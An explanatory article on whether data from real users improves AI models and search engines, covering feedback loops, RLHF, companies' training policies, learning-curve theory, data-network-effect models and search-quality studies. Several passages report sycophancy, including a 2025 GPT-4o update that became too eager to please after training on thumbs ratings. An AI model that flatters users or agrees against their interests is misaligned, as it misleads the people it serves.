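# Does Data from Deployed Use Improve AI Models and Their Alignment?

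## What does it mean for an AI system to learn from its users?

An AI system learns from its users when its developer records what people do with it and uses the record to change the system. Search engines worked this way long before chatbots existed. Their operators log which results people click and can move the popular ones up the page. Recommender systems, which pick the next video, song or product to show someone, use the same kind of log. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also keep records, and theirs contain more information because a conversation includes the user's request, the system's answer and often the user's complaint about the answer.

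Such records of what users ask, see, click, accept, edit, rate or say next while using a deployed system, meaning one open to real users, are called interaction data. A deployment feedback loop is the cycle in which a developer releases a system, records its use, changes it based on those records and releases it again. Companies commonly say this loop improves their products. OpenAI tells users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it". If this is true and the effect is large, the company with the most users has an advantage that rivals will struggle to copy. The loop can also affect alignment, the degree to which a model acts as its developers and users intend and in people's considered interests. Data from real use can show a developer what people need in situations that nobody thought to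 test, but training on it can also teach a model to tell people what they like to hear.

### What a user's behaviour reveals

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that adds up the amounts in column B only for rows marked "paid" in column A. The chatbot offers a formula that adds up the whole column. The user tries it and writes back that the total includes the unpaid invoices. The chatbot then supplies a conditional sum, the user copies it, and the conversation ends.

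Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as clicking thumbs-down under the first answer or picking the better of two formulas that the product shows side by side. Rating an answer takes effort, and many users never do it.

The rest of the exchange contains implicit feedback, which a developer has to infer from the user's behaviour. The correction is fairly strong evidence that the first formula failed, and the copying suggests that the second one worked. The end of the conversation is much harder to interpret. This user left because the problem was solved, but a less careful user would have pasted in the first formula, not checked the total, and left even sooner. In the log, that faulty answer would look like a quick success. If the same person returns to the chatbot the next day, the developer has a measure of engagement (how much and how often people use a product),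 which is even weaker evidence of whether the formula was right.

### Once around the loop

A language model does not change during a conversation with a user. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed between updates. Some chatbots have a memory feature that stores notes about a user and inserts them into later prompts. This changes the answers that user gets but does not retrain the model. For the model itself to learn from a conversation, several more steps have to happen after release.

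The developer first logs data from use. The list in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* includes prompts, uploaded files, generated answers, the model's "thinking steps", interaction logs, crash information and feedback. The developer then drops the conversations it has promised not to use and tries to remove personal details from the rest. Anthropic says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it de-links chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data before use.

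Training needs something more definite than the text and clicks that remain. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down converts easily into a plus or a minus, but a person or another model has to read a complaint about unpaid invoices and recognise it as a correction. Alternatively, a reviewer can write the formula that the chatbot should have given.

Training on this material happens during post-training, which follows the first large-scale training on text and shapes how a model answers and acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's post-training procedure in two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, each answer receives a score, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring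 answers more likely.

Where does the score come from? In reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual set-up the reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

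1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores 2 points higher, people should choose it about 88% of the time. Once the reward model fits the comparisons reasonably well, it can score millions of answers that no person has read. It will also reproduce any consistent bias in the judgments it learned from. If people tended to pick the more confidently stated of two wrong formulas, the reward model will give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

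The "human feedback" in RLHF need not come from users. A developer can pay people to compare answers to prompts its own staff wrote, and the resulting model has learned from human feedback without any interaction data. People often treat human feedback and interaction data as the same thing, which causes a lot of confusion about how much chatbots learn from their users.

In practice, developers combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec (its written account of how its models should behave) and whether users like the answer. It says that the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. In April 2025 it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal for an update to GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

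The developer checks the new version before releasing it. OpenAI used fixed test sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests and finally an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions on live users. A small number of users got the candidate model, and the company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their patterns of use. After release the cycle restarts, but the new model gives different answers, so users react to different things. Feedback on an old answer is of limited use for training a model that would no longer give it. Developers therefore value on-policy data, which comes from the same version of the model that they are training. The company behind the coding tool Cursor has even retrained its model on live use repeatedly, at short intervals.

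### Four uses of the same record

The spreadsheet exchange could influence the next model in four quite different ways.

The conversation could serve as a realistic prompt. The developer would keep the request, discard the user's reaction, and get a good answer from an expert, a stronger model, or a program that runs the formula and checks the total. The conversation could instead supply a reward signal, in which case the developer would use the user's reaction. It could also help to find a failure. Someone at the company might notice that users often correct the model's answers to requests for conditional sums and commission new training examples, and the original conversation may never enter training. Similar conversations could also help to test a new version, by showing whether users in an A/B test correct it less often than the old one.

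Companies seldom separate these uses of data. OpenAI says it will use data that business customers choose to share from its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models) to identify usage patterns, measure quality and inform future evaluation and training, which covers nearly everything above. Yet the differences matter a great deal for alignment. A developer that takes only prompts from its users learns what people ask for but keeps its own standard for a good answer, while one that also takes its reward from users lets them set part of that standard. Testing falls in between. User approval isn't used in the training run, but if a company keeps releasing whichever candidate users like best, its models will still drift towards what users like, though more slowly.

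### What companies do with consumer chats in late 2026

Training on conversations from ordinary consumer accounts is mostly opt-out. Data sharing is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans until the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. When Gemini's equivalent setting, Keep activity, is on, Google uses chats for purposes that include training generative models. The setting was on by default for adults in March 2025, when it was called Gemini Apps Activity. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site for storing and sharing code, also adopted an opt-out policy for its coding assistant, Copilot. From 24 April 2026 it trains on prompts, outputs, code snippets and file names from individual plans unless the user opts out, as The Decoder reported in *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*.

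Anthropic's policy is a little harder to classify as opt-in or opt-out. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the policy as giving users a choice about whether their data is used for training. New users would choose a setting at sign-up, and after 8 October 2025 existing users had to choose one to keep using Claude. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), an entry for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms, described the new policy as a move from opt-in to opt-out because it permits training unless the user disables the setting. If a user consents, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days.

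Opting out of training generally covers only new conversations. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that earlier data stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way. Explicit feedback can also be exempt from the opt-out. A user who has opted out and then clicks thumbs up or down may release the entire conversation to OpenAI. With Keep activity off, a user who sends feedback to Google also sends up to the last 24 hours of chats. Anthropic has a similar exception for thumbs ratings, and another for conversations that it flags for safety review. As a result, the users who provide ratings are not quite the same group as the users whose ordinary conversations are used for training.

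AI companies mostly do not train on business customers' data. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces or from the API. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the same default for its commercial products, with an exception for feedback, and GitHub exempts Copilot's Business and Enterprise customers. These companies therefore learn more from user data about individuals' questions than about the work that firms pay for, which is a drawback if they want to improve models at that work.

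People also read some of the chats. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. According to internal documents that Cox saw, the contractors were training ChatGPT to stop presenting itself as human-like and to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users or agree with them when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. The contractors do not see usernames, but Constantin (2026) noted in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they can see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. OpenAI first runs the text through a filter to remove identifying details, but acknowledges that the filter misses some.

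Whether users knew about this is in dispute. As of December 2026, OpenAI's help pages state that staff and service providers may access content to improve models unless the user has opted out. But Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that the company misled them. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review, and Google has reviewers who judge Gemini's answers and suggest better ones, working from chats that the company keeps for up to three years.

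In Project Lily, the prompts come from users, but OpenAI pays reviewers to judge the replies. So a reviewer can mark down a flattering reply that the user enjoyed.

All of these policies set out what a company may do. They give no figures for how much conversation data goes into a training run or for its effect on the model. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that once the data goes into training, outsiders do not know how companies clean it or what they do with it.

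### How much better than what?

The causal question is how much better a system becomes when its developer trains on interaction data than it would if the developer spent the same effort on other data. Training on interaction data will probably produce a better model than doing nothing, but that comparison is not very useful because nobody proposes that alternative.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of money, computing power and staff time. If it spends part of the budget collecting, filtering and training on interaction data, it gets a system of quality Q_user. If it spends that part on the best alternative instead, it gets a system of quality Q_other. The contribution of interaction data is Q_user − Q_other, which may be large, small or negative. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists several other sources: public web pages, data from partners, material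 from human trainers and researchers, and, increasingly, synthetic data, which models help to generate. Interaction data accumulates as a by-product of running the service, so the same budget may buy far more of it than of the alternatives, although reading and filtering it still use some of the budget.

A related quantity is the returns to data, the gain in quality from additional data with the algorithm held fixed. It is easier to measure but narrower. A model that improves steadily with every extra million conversations might still improve faster with an equally expensive set of expert-written answers.

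A product's user numbers and quality can rise together whether interaction data is decisive or worthless. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users between 2022 and 2026 and became far more capable over the same years. But people choose a product because it is good, so the improvements may have attracted the users. Money can also produce both, since a company that raises billions can buy computing power and advertising. And models were improving across the whole industry in that period, for reasons unrelated to any one company's logs.

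Companies' internal results come closer to answering the question but don't settle it. The Decoder reported that GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, defended the Copilot change by saying that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. A comparison with a model given the same amount of extra training on other code would help show whether the interaction data caused that gain, but the report mentions none. Acceptance is also an odd measure here because it is one of the behaviours that interaction logs record, so a model could learn to write code that people accept more readily without writing code that works more often.

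An ordinary A/B test does not isolate the effect of the data either. OpenAI builds its updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them, so comparing the new release with the old one measures the combined effect of all the changes. Isolating the data's effect would require two versions that differ only in their training data, random assignment of users to each, and a measure of quality that was not itself the training signal.

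## What does theory say about the value of more user data?

Outsiders can rarely run the experiment that would isolate the effect of interaction data, so much of the debate relies on theory. Statistical theory describes how fast errors fall as records accumulate. Economists mostly assume some improvement and ask whether it lets one company widen its lead over rivals.

### The learning curve

Error usually falls quickly with the first data and more slowly after that. A common formula for this is

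E(n) = E_min + a·n^(−b).

Here n is the number of training examples, and E(n) is the system's error on new cases after training on them. E_min is the error that remains no matter how much data is added, for instance because two people can type the same words into a search engine and want different things. The rest, a·n^(−b), is the reducible error. The constant a sets its size, and b sets how quickly it shrinks as n grows.

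With b = 0.3, doubling the data removes about 19% of the reducible error (2^(−0.3) ≈ 0.81), and ten times the data removes about half. Suppose a system has 5% irreducible and 10% reducible error. Ten times the data lowers the total error from 15% to 10%, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 7.5%. The second step takes ten times as many extra examples as the first and reduces the error by half as much.

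*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) fitted curves like this to translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found values of b between 0.07 and 0.35. At 0.07, halving the reducible error takes about 20,000 times as much data. Language tasks had some of the flattest curves, and *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) projected that these tasks would need the largest increases in data to reach their accuracy targets. The curves come from ordinary training sets rather than logs of use, so they give a plausible range for b but not its value for any particular product.

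Better model designs lowered *a* in these experiments but did not change *b*. This is a problem for a company that relies on its data, because at *b* = 0.3, a rival whose design halves *a* can match the company's performance with a tenth of the examples. If *b* is smaller, the rival needs even fewer.

### Why rare cases matter

Suppose a search engine estimates how often people click a certain result. If the true click rate is p and the engine has shown the result n times, the standard error of the estimate (roughly, the typical size of the mistake) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 0.2, increasing n from 3 to 30 reduces the standard error from about 0.23 to 0.07, while increasing n from one million to ten million reduces it from 0.0004 to 0.00013.

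Both tenfold increases cut the error by the same proportion, but only the first is likely to change what users see. After three showings, there is a 51% chance that nobody has clicked, so the engine could easily rank a good result too low. After a million showings, its estimate of the click rate is accurate enough for almost any ranking decision. The value of more users therefore depends heavily on how much of the product's use consists of cases for which it has little data.

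A long list of rare cases can also explain why b is so small. Estimating a single unknown rate would give b = 0.5. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies a deliberately simple learner that memorises items, so it gets an item right only if it has seen that item before. If item i turns up with probability θ_i, the expected error after n examples is the sum over all items of θ_i(1 − θ_i)^n, the probability that item i comes next and was not among the first n. If the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−k), with k above 1, as is roughly true of words, the error falls as n^(−b), with b = 1 − 1/k. The learner soon learns the common items, and most of the remaining error comes from items that turn up about once in n examples.

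*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports a k of about 1.5 for a collection of programming-contest code and about 1 for Wikipedia text and stories. By Hutter's formula, b would be about 0.33 for the code and close to zero for the prose. Real language models can answer unseen questions by generalising from similar ones, so the memorising learner probably exaggerates how often a case must occur to be learned. But *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) presents a theory built for language models that also predicts b from the data, using how quickly uncertainty about the next word falls as the preceding text gets longer and how quickly the statistical links between words fade with distance. The predictions matched the curves of trained models without further fitting.

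### Learning across users and learning within one user

A company can improve its product quickly as it collects data and still lose to a rival. The claim that data protects a company from rivals usually rests on a data network effect, in which more users bring more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users.

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) modelled an incumbent and an entrant that both improve their products by learning from customers. In each period the firms set prices, and all consumers buy from whichever firm offers the better deal. Firm i's product is worth s_i + f_i(N_i) to a consumer, where s_i is its value without learning and f_i(N_i) is the value added by learning from N_i earlier periods of sales.

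A firm will sell at a loss today if the data will earn the money back later. As a result, the entrant wins this period and every later one if its product advantage, s_E − s_I, is at least

Δ = (1 − δ) Σ δ^j [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next period relative to this one. Δ compares the value of learning if the incumbent served everyone from now on with the value of learning if the entrant did, giving more weight to earlier periods.

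Suppose the products are otherwise equal. The incumbent's data adds 10 units of value per period, and more data would not increase that. The entrant has no data but has a better algorithm, which would add nothing in the first period and 12 units in every later one. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the entrant's learning is worth a discounted average of 10.8 units per period, so it wins by subsidising its first customers. With δ = 0.8, the average is only 9.6, and the incumbent wins. The outcome therefore depends on how much the firms can still learn and how much they value future periods, as well as on what they already know.

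The entrant needs the subsidy to win. If both products had to be free, consumers would compare 10 with 0 today and stay with the product they already use. This limits how well the model applies to search engines and free chatbots, whose owners can't easily pay people to use them, although they can offer generous usage limits.

The firms so far have learned across users, meaning that one customer's data improves the product for all customers. Google Maps does this when it predicts traffic from many drivers' movements. Hagiu and Wright also consider learning within one user, as when a thermostat learns a household's habits. In that version, N_i is the number of times a particular customer has bought from the firm. Chatbots can learn in both ways, since training on conversations may improve answers for everyone and a memory feature improves them for one person.

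The same condition decides which firm wins whether learning is across users or within one user, but the winner earns more from learning across users. With learning within one user, each purchase from the leader makes the rival's product a relatively worse alternative for that customer in future, so forward-looking customers want a lower price in return. This kind of learning creates a switching cost, but Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?* that it gives the firm no advantage in competing for new customers.

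People have a reason to care which product others will choose only when the two versions are combined. Someone who expects to become attached to one search engine will want the one that is going to improve most, which is the one other people pick. If everyone expects the incumbent to stay ahead, it can win even when the entrant would create more value. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this, even though users can switch to Bing freely.

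Business chatbots may work differently. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) gives the example of a customised ChatGPT that improves as a company's employees use it, without passing what it learns to the general model. The company would find it harder to switch to another provider, but other customers would not benefit from its data.

### Markets that tip to one firm

In Hagiu and Wright's model, all consumers value the products in the same way, so one firm serves everybody and would do so even if data were worthless. *Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) allows consumers' tastes to differ, so two similar firms can share the market. Data then drives the market towards one of them.

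Their firms compete on quality, q_1 and q_2. Firm 1's share of demand is (1 + q_1 − q_2)/2 until the gap reaches 1 in either direction, at which point the better firm has everyone. Users pay nothing, and revenue is proportional to market share, as it might be for a search engine funded by advertising. Raising quality by x costs

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D),

where D is the firm's market share in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate, and α measures how much user data helps. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a firm with 80% of the market pays 0.175 to raise its quality by 0.5. Its rival with 20% pays 0.325.

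The leader can improve more cheaply, which widens its lead and makes the next improvement cheaper still. If the firms compete for long enough, the market tips to one of them from almost any starting point. With the same values of γ and α, the market stays shared for 20 periods only if the starting gap falls in a band at most 0.21 wide, out of a possible 2. For 40 periods, the band is at most 0.02 wide. Once the market tips, both firms largely stop innovating, the loser because it knows the winner could match any improvement at lower cost, and the winner because the loser is then little threat.

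The model's assumptions limit how far this result can be trusted. The firms take turns investing, only the previous period's data counts, and quality has no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if quality had a limit, the smaller firm could catch up once the leader came close to it. The learning curve has such a limit, because error can't fall below E_min. The cost formula also depends on a firm's share of users rather than how many it has. A firm with 20% of a billion users therefore faces the same handicap as one with 20% of a thousand, although the learning curve implies that the larger firm would gain much less from the data it lacks. So the model shows what happens if more data keeps making improvement cheaper, but doesn't establish whether it does.

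The two models also differ on the effects of requiring a dominant firm to share its data. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing gives both firms the same costs and removes the cause of tipping. Hagiu and Wright find that sharing can backfire, because an entrant that expects to receive the data anyway has less reason to cut prices to win customers.

### What weakens the advantage

Diminishing returns shrink a leader's advantage even if its share of the data stays the same. Suppose the leader has ten times as much data as its rival, and b = 0.3. If the rival's reducible error is 10%, the leader's is 5%. Once each has ten times as much data as before, their errors are 5% and 2.5%, so the gap has halved. For some products, more data stops being useful almost at once. Hagiu and Wright give this as one reason why Nest, which made the first smart thermostat, now has serious competitors.

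Old data also loses value. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 on Reddit posts and tested how well it predicted the next word in later posts. After about seven years, training on 100 megabytes of the old text gave the same accuracy as training on 50 megabytes of current text. The researchers also proved that when the thing being predicted changes over time, even an unlimited amount of old data can be worth only a finite amount of recent data. An incumbent's archive may therefore be a weaker barrier to competitors than its size suggests.

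A rival may not need the incumbent's users. People join a messaging service because their friends are on it, and a newcomer can't buy that network. Users of a product that learns from data don't care about the other users as such, so a newcomer can often make up for having fewer of them with purchased data or a better algorithm, as Hagiu and Wright (2021) argue in *Data-enabled learning*. For example, the Japanese start-up VAAK acquired 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage to train software that spots shoplifting. Speech-recognition programs once had to learn each user's voice, but public datasets and better algorithms have removed most of that need. It is much harder to find substitutes for TikTok's records of what its users like to watch.

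Logs are also limited to the options the system chose to show. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) describes this for systems such as news recommenders, which record how users respond to the recommended articles but not how they would have responded to others. *Information Theoretic Counterfactual Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Feedback* (2020) gives an example with two users and three items, which make six possible pairings. The system shows three of them and gets two clicks, so the observed click rate is 0.67. If the other three would have produced no clicks, the true rate across all six is 0.33.

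Collecting more records in the same way would only make the engine's wrong estimate more precise. Chat logs have the same gap. The log of the earlier spreadsheet exchange contains the two formulas the chatbot offered, but no pivot table, which might have suited the user better.

Engineers can partly correct this selection bias by giving more weight to options the system seldom showed. If it showed an item on one in ten suitable occasions, each click on that item can count ten times. Weighting can't help with items the system never showed. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2022) points out that the information in the logs limits all such corrections, and proposes a way to choose which additional options to try. Experimenting gives some users worse results, but a small firm that does it well may learn more per user than a large one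 that keeps showing the options it already favours.

### What strengthens it

The argument for more user data is strongest where rare situations make up much of a product's use. With ten times as many users, a search engine receives a query 30 times instead of 3, and new rare queries keep arriving. *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2023) puts rare queries at 74% of search traffic. Rare cases can also matter more than their frequency suggests. A driver-assistance system that is right 90% of the time may be nearly worthless, and most of its value may come from the last few percentage points of accuracy. A film recommender, by contrast, can get unusual cases wrong without doing much harm.

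Personalisation turns common cases into rare ones by dividing the data among groups of users. Thirty observations of a query are enough for a rough estimate of what people want on average. If the engine divides users into ten groups with different tastes, it has three observations per group, and the standard error in the earlier example goes back up to 0.23. Knowing more about each user helps the engine find people with similar tastes and learn from their clicks. *Data Network Effects* (Schaefer and Sapi, 2019) found in Yahoo's logs that results for a query improved faster when the engine had more data on the people searching for it.

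Changing tastes reduce the value of a large firm's archive, but they also make a steady supply of new data more important, and the firm with the most current users has the largest supply. How quickly data loses value varies widely by subject. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021) estimated that Reddit text loses half its value for predicting new posts in about 3 years for world news, 4.6 for politics and more than 100 for history.

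A rough calculation can treat old data as a smaller amount of new data, using the 3-year figure for how long data takes to lose half its value. An entrant that attracts as many users as a long-established incumbent will then have half as much useful data as the incumbent after three years and three quarters as much after six. An entrant with a tenth of the users will never have more than a tenth of the incumbent's useful data. Because old records lose value as new ones arrive, neither firm's useful stock grows indefinitely, so diminishing returns no longer close the gap in error. With b = 0.3 and equally good algorithms, the smaller firm would have about twice the incumbent's reducible error for as long as it stayed that size.

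## How much does click data improve a search engine?

Search engines offer some of the best evidence on how much additional data helps, because people repeat the same queries and the engine records what they click. The main studies agree that results for a query improve as more people search for it, and that the improvement slows. They seem to disagree about how much this matters. Klein and colleagues conclude that small engines need the market leader's data to compete. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimate that giving Google's data to Microsoft's Bing would barely change how many people use Bing.

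Much of the evidence uses the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks on a result. Some researchers count only clicks on the top result, which gives much lower numbers. The measure is convenient but rough, because people click on pages that turn out to be useless and sometimes find what they need on the results page without clicking.

### Following a query as its clicks add up

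Popular queries have higher click-through rates than rare ones, but many of them are also easier to answer. Someone who searches for "facebook.com" wants one particular page, and an engine needs very little data to find it. Comparing popular queries with rare ones therefore exaggerates the value of data.

In *Scale Effects in Web Search* (2017), He, Kannan and colleagues avoided this problem by following individual queries over time. From browser logs covering hundreds of billions of searches on two large engines, they picked about 18,000 queries that received fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months but between 1,000 and 2,000 over the year. They checked whether the click-through rate rose from one block of 100 clicks to the next.

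The measure of search quality rose by about 2 percentage points over 1,000 clicks on both engines, from a starting level of roughly 70%. The margin of error was about one point. A simple comparison of queries with more and less history showed a difference of around 20 points, but most of that gap is probably because the queries with more history were easier. New web pages don't explain the 2-point gain, since about 98% of the clicks went to pages that weren't new to the engine.

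Whether 2 points is a lot depends on how far apart competing engines are. He et al. imagine an entrant that reaches 60% without click data, while established engines reach about 70%. Then 2 or 3 points would be 20–30% of the range in which engines compete, though the 60% is only an illustration. Their comparison also leaves out each query's first 100 clicks, from which the engine has probably learned a good deal.

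The people who type a query can also change. When a news story breaks, the first searchers want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date, which they can often do without clicking. Allcott and colleagues found this kind of drift in Bing's logs for 43,991 search terms that had not appeared on Bing in the previous year. Click rates fell gradually while the top result stayed the same, and jumped when Bing replaced it. To remove the drift, the researchers used only the changes in click rate that they could attribute to a different page taking the top position.

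They fitted the curve

r(n) = α + β(n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where n is the number of earlier searches for the query and r(n) is the share of searches that lead to a click on the top result. The constant β sets the size of the gain, and θ sets how fast it tails off. If θ were exactly 1, the curve would be logarithmic, and each doubling of n would add the same amount. The estimates were β = 0.0056 and θ = 0.95, which is close to that. Going from 100 earlier searches to 200 adds about half a percentage point, and the next half point or so takes another 200 searches.

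This agrees fairly well with the older study. Going from 300 to 1,900 searches adds about 2 points in He and colleagues' figures and 1.5 in Allcott and colleagues'. Applied to all of Bing's traffic, the curve predicts that access to Google's data would raise the click-through rate on Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%.

Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it needs strong assumptions. For example, they assume that more data on a query affects clicks only by changing the results and their order. They also assume that a curve fitted to new queries holds for old and very popular ones, although few new queries ever become that popular.

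The main estimate also leaves out what an engine learns about one query from another. He et al. found a lot of room for such learning. When they grouped queries that had led people to the same pages, 1.1 billion rare queries reduced to about a tenth as many distinct purposes. With more searches overall, the engine found more of these links between queries, so even a query that nobody has typed before can benefit from a large log. Allcott et al. got similar results from a version of their model that allows learning across queries.

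### Does it help to know the searcher?

Schaefer and Sapi found that search results improve faster when an engine knows more about its searchers. They used about 80 million Yahoo searches from July 2010, and compared queries whose searchers had long histories on Yahoo with queries whose searchers had short ones. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top unpaid result, since a user who went back and tried something further down had presumably not found what they wanted.

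For queries that started the month with a 25% success rate and drew 10,000 searches, the success rate rose by about 8 points if the searchers had longer histories and by about 4.8 points if they had shorter ones. The difference in history was small: users with longer histories averaged 4.8 recorded searches, and those with shorter histories averaged 2.8. However, these counts come from a one-month sample and are a proxy for much longer records.

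This is decent evidence that the two types of data reinforce each other, but it doesn't come from an experiment, so frequent Yahoo users may simply have made searches that were easier to answer well. Schaefer and Sapi cite work by Chiou and Tucker, who found no sign that search results got worse when engines kept personal data for less time. Schaefer and Sapi had more detailed data, which may explain the difference.

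### Changing only the data

Cliqz, a small German search engine that promised its users privacy, ran a nearly ideal experiment for Klein and colleagues in April 2020, days before it closed. It kept its ranking algorithm and its index of web pages fixed and varied only how much of the record of past clicks the algorithm could use. It produced results for 5,000 queries at 12 levels of data, from the full record down to 0.1% of it.

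Two research assistants and 563 online workers then rated the top five results for 493 of these queries on a scale from 1 (completely dissatisfied) to 7 (completely satisfied). They rated Cliqz's results at five of the 12 levels, along with Google's and Bing's, without knowing which engine had produced them.

The table shows how Cliqz's average rating for each type of query changed when it had only part of its data instead of all of it. The figures come from a regression in Klein and colleagues' supplement that adjusts for differences between assessors and between queries.

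| Type of query | Share of traffic | 50% of data | 20% of data | 10% of data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 11% | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.61 |
| Popular | 6% | −0.03 | −0.21 | −0.27 | −0.97 |
| Less popular | 10% | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.66 | −3.14 |
| Rare | 18% | −0.13 | −0.35 | −0.73 | −2.78 |
| Rarest | 56% | −0.31 | −0.52 | −0.93 | −2.79 |

Removing 90% of Cliqz's data did not visibly harm results for the most popular queries. For the rarest queries, removing half the data lowered ratings by about 0.3 points, and removing 90% lowered them by nearly a full point. Ratings for rare queries were still rising when Cliqz used all its data, so more data would probably have improved them further.

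Cliqz's method of removing data may exaggerate the drop just below 100%. Cliqz multiplied the number of clicks on each page by the chosen fraction and rounded down. At the 50% level, a page with ten clicks kept five, but a page with one click kept none. Deleting half the clicks at random would have kept about half of those single clicks, which make up much of an engine's data on a rare query.

Blank pages also account for part of the effect. With 1% of its data, Cliqz returned nothing for half the queries, and the researchers gave each blank page the lowest rating. When they dropped every query that came up blank at any level of data, ratings still rose with more data, but less steeply. However, Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller records. An engine that really had so little data would probably have had a worse algorithm too, so the experiment may understate the effect in this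 respect.

Much of Cliqz's click data may have come from searches on other engines. The company's software also ran in some people's Firefox browsers, where it recorded searches on any engine, including Google, so Cliqz was learning partly from which Google results people chose. The experiment is therefore less direct evidence of what a small engine can learn from its own users, but better evidence of what it could learn from Google's users.

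A field experiment in China supports the same conclusion. Klein and colleagues report that Lei, Chen and Sen worked with a smaller search engine that received data from the market leader, and cut off that data for some users. The click-through rate on search suggestions fell by 4.6% for those users.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Klein and colleagues count 74% of traffic as rare queries, but this figure may overstate the problem for Google's competitors. They measured rarity in one week of searches by people running Cliqz's software, and queries in the two rarest groups in their table averaged 1.2 and 1.0 searches that week. A query that Cliqz's small group of users typed once may reach Google thousands of times.

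Allcott and colleagues found that 38.7% of searches on Bing over a year were for queries searched fewer than 100 times. That is still a large share, but it is much lower than the figure for Cliqz, even though this definition of rare is much looser. A query that is rarely or never searched on Cliqz can be searched often on Bing.

Cliqz was also further behind Google than Bing was. For the rarest queries, the assessors gave Google an average of 5.70, Bing 5.46 and Cliqz 4.70. If data explained these gaps entirely, Google's data would raise Bing's rating by 0.24 and Cliqz's by a full point. That assumption is generous, since Google may also have a better algorithm and a larger index. For the most popular queries, Bing scored 6.40, slightly above Google's 6.32, and Cliqz scored 6.13. The same data could therefore help Bing only a little and still help a start-up a lot.

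Some of the remaining difference comes from how the studies measured search quality. An average click-through rate combines hard queries with a great many easy ones, on which more data won't help. It also counts only clicks on the top result, so it doesn't change when a terrible list becomes a mediocre one if users ignore the top result in both. A rating does capture that improvement. There is no good way to convert a point on Klein and colleagues' scale into percentage points of clicks, so the two sets of results may be compatible, but we can't tell whether they are equal.

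The experiment does not show whether Cliqz could have matched Google if it had received all of Google's data. The researchers could test no more data than Cliqz had, and Google has far more.

### Do better results win users?

A data network effect also requires better results to attract more users. Allcott and colleagues tested this with 2,354 people in the United States who searched on desktop or laptop computers. They offered most of the Google users among them $10 to use Bing for two weeks. For a random half of that group, a browser extension secretly reversed the order of the unpaid results on Bing's first page, so the best result usually ended up at the bottom.

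Participants noticed that the results were worse. They clicked the top result in about 8% of searches, down from about 24%, and rated Bing's quality lower. After the two weeks, everyone chose which engine to keep. Reversing the results reduced Bing's share of searches by 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points.

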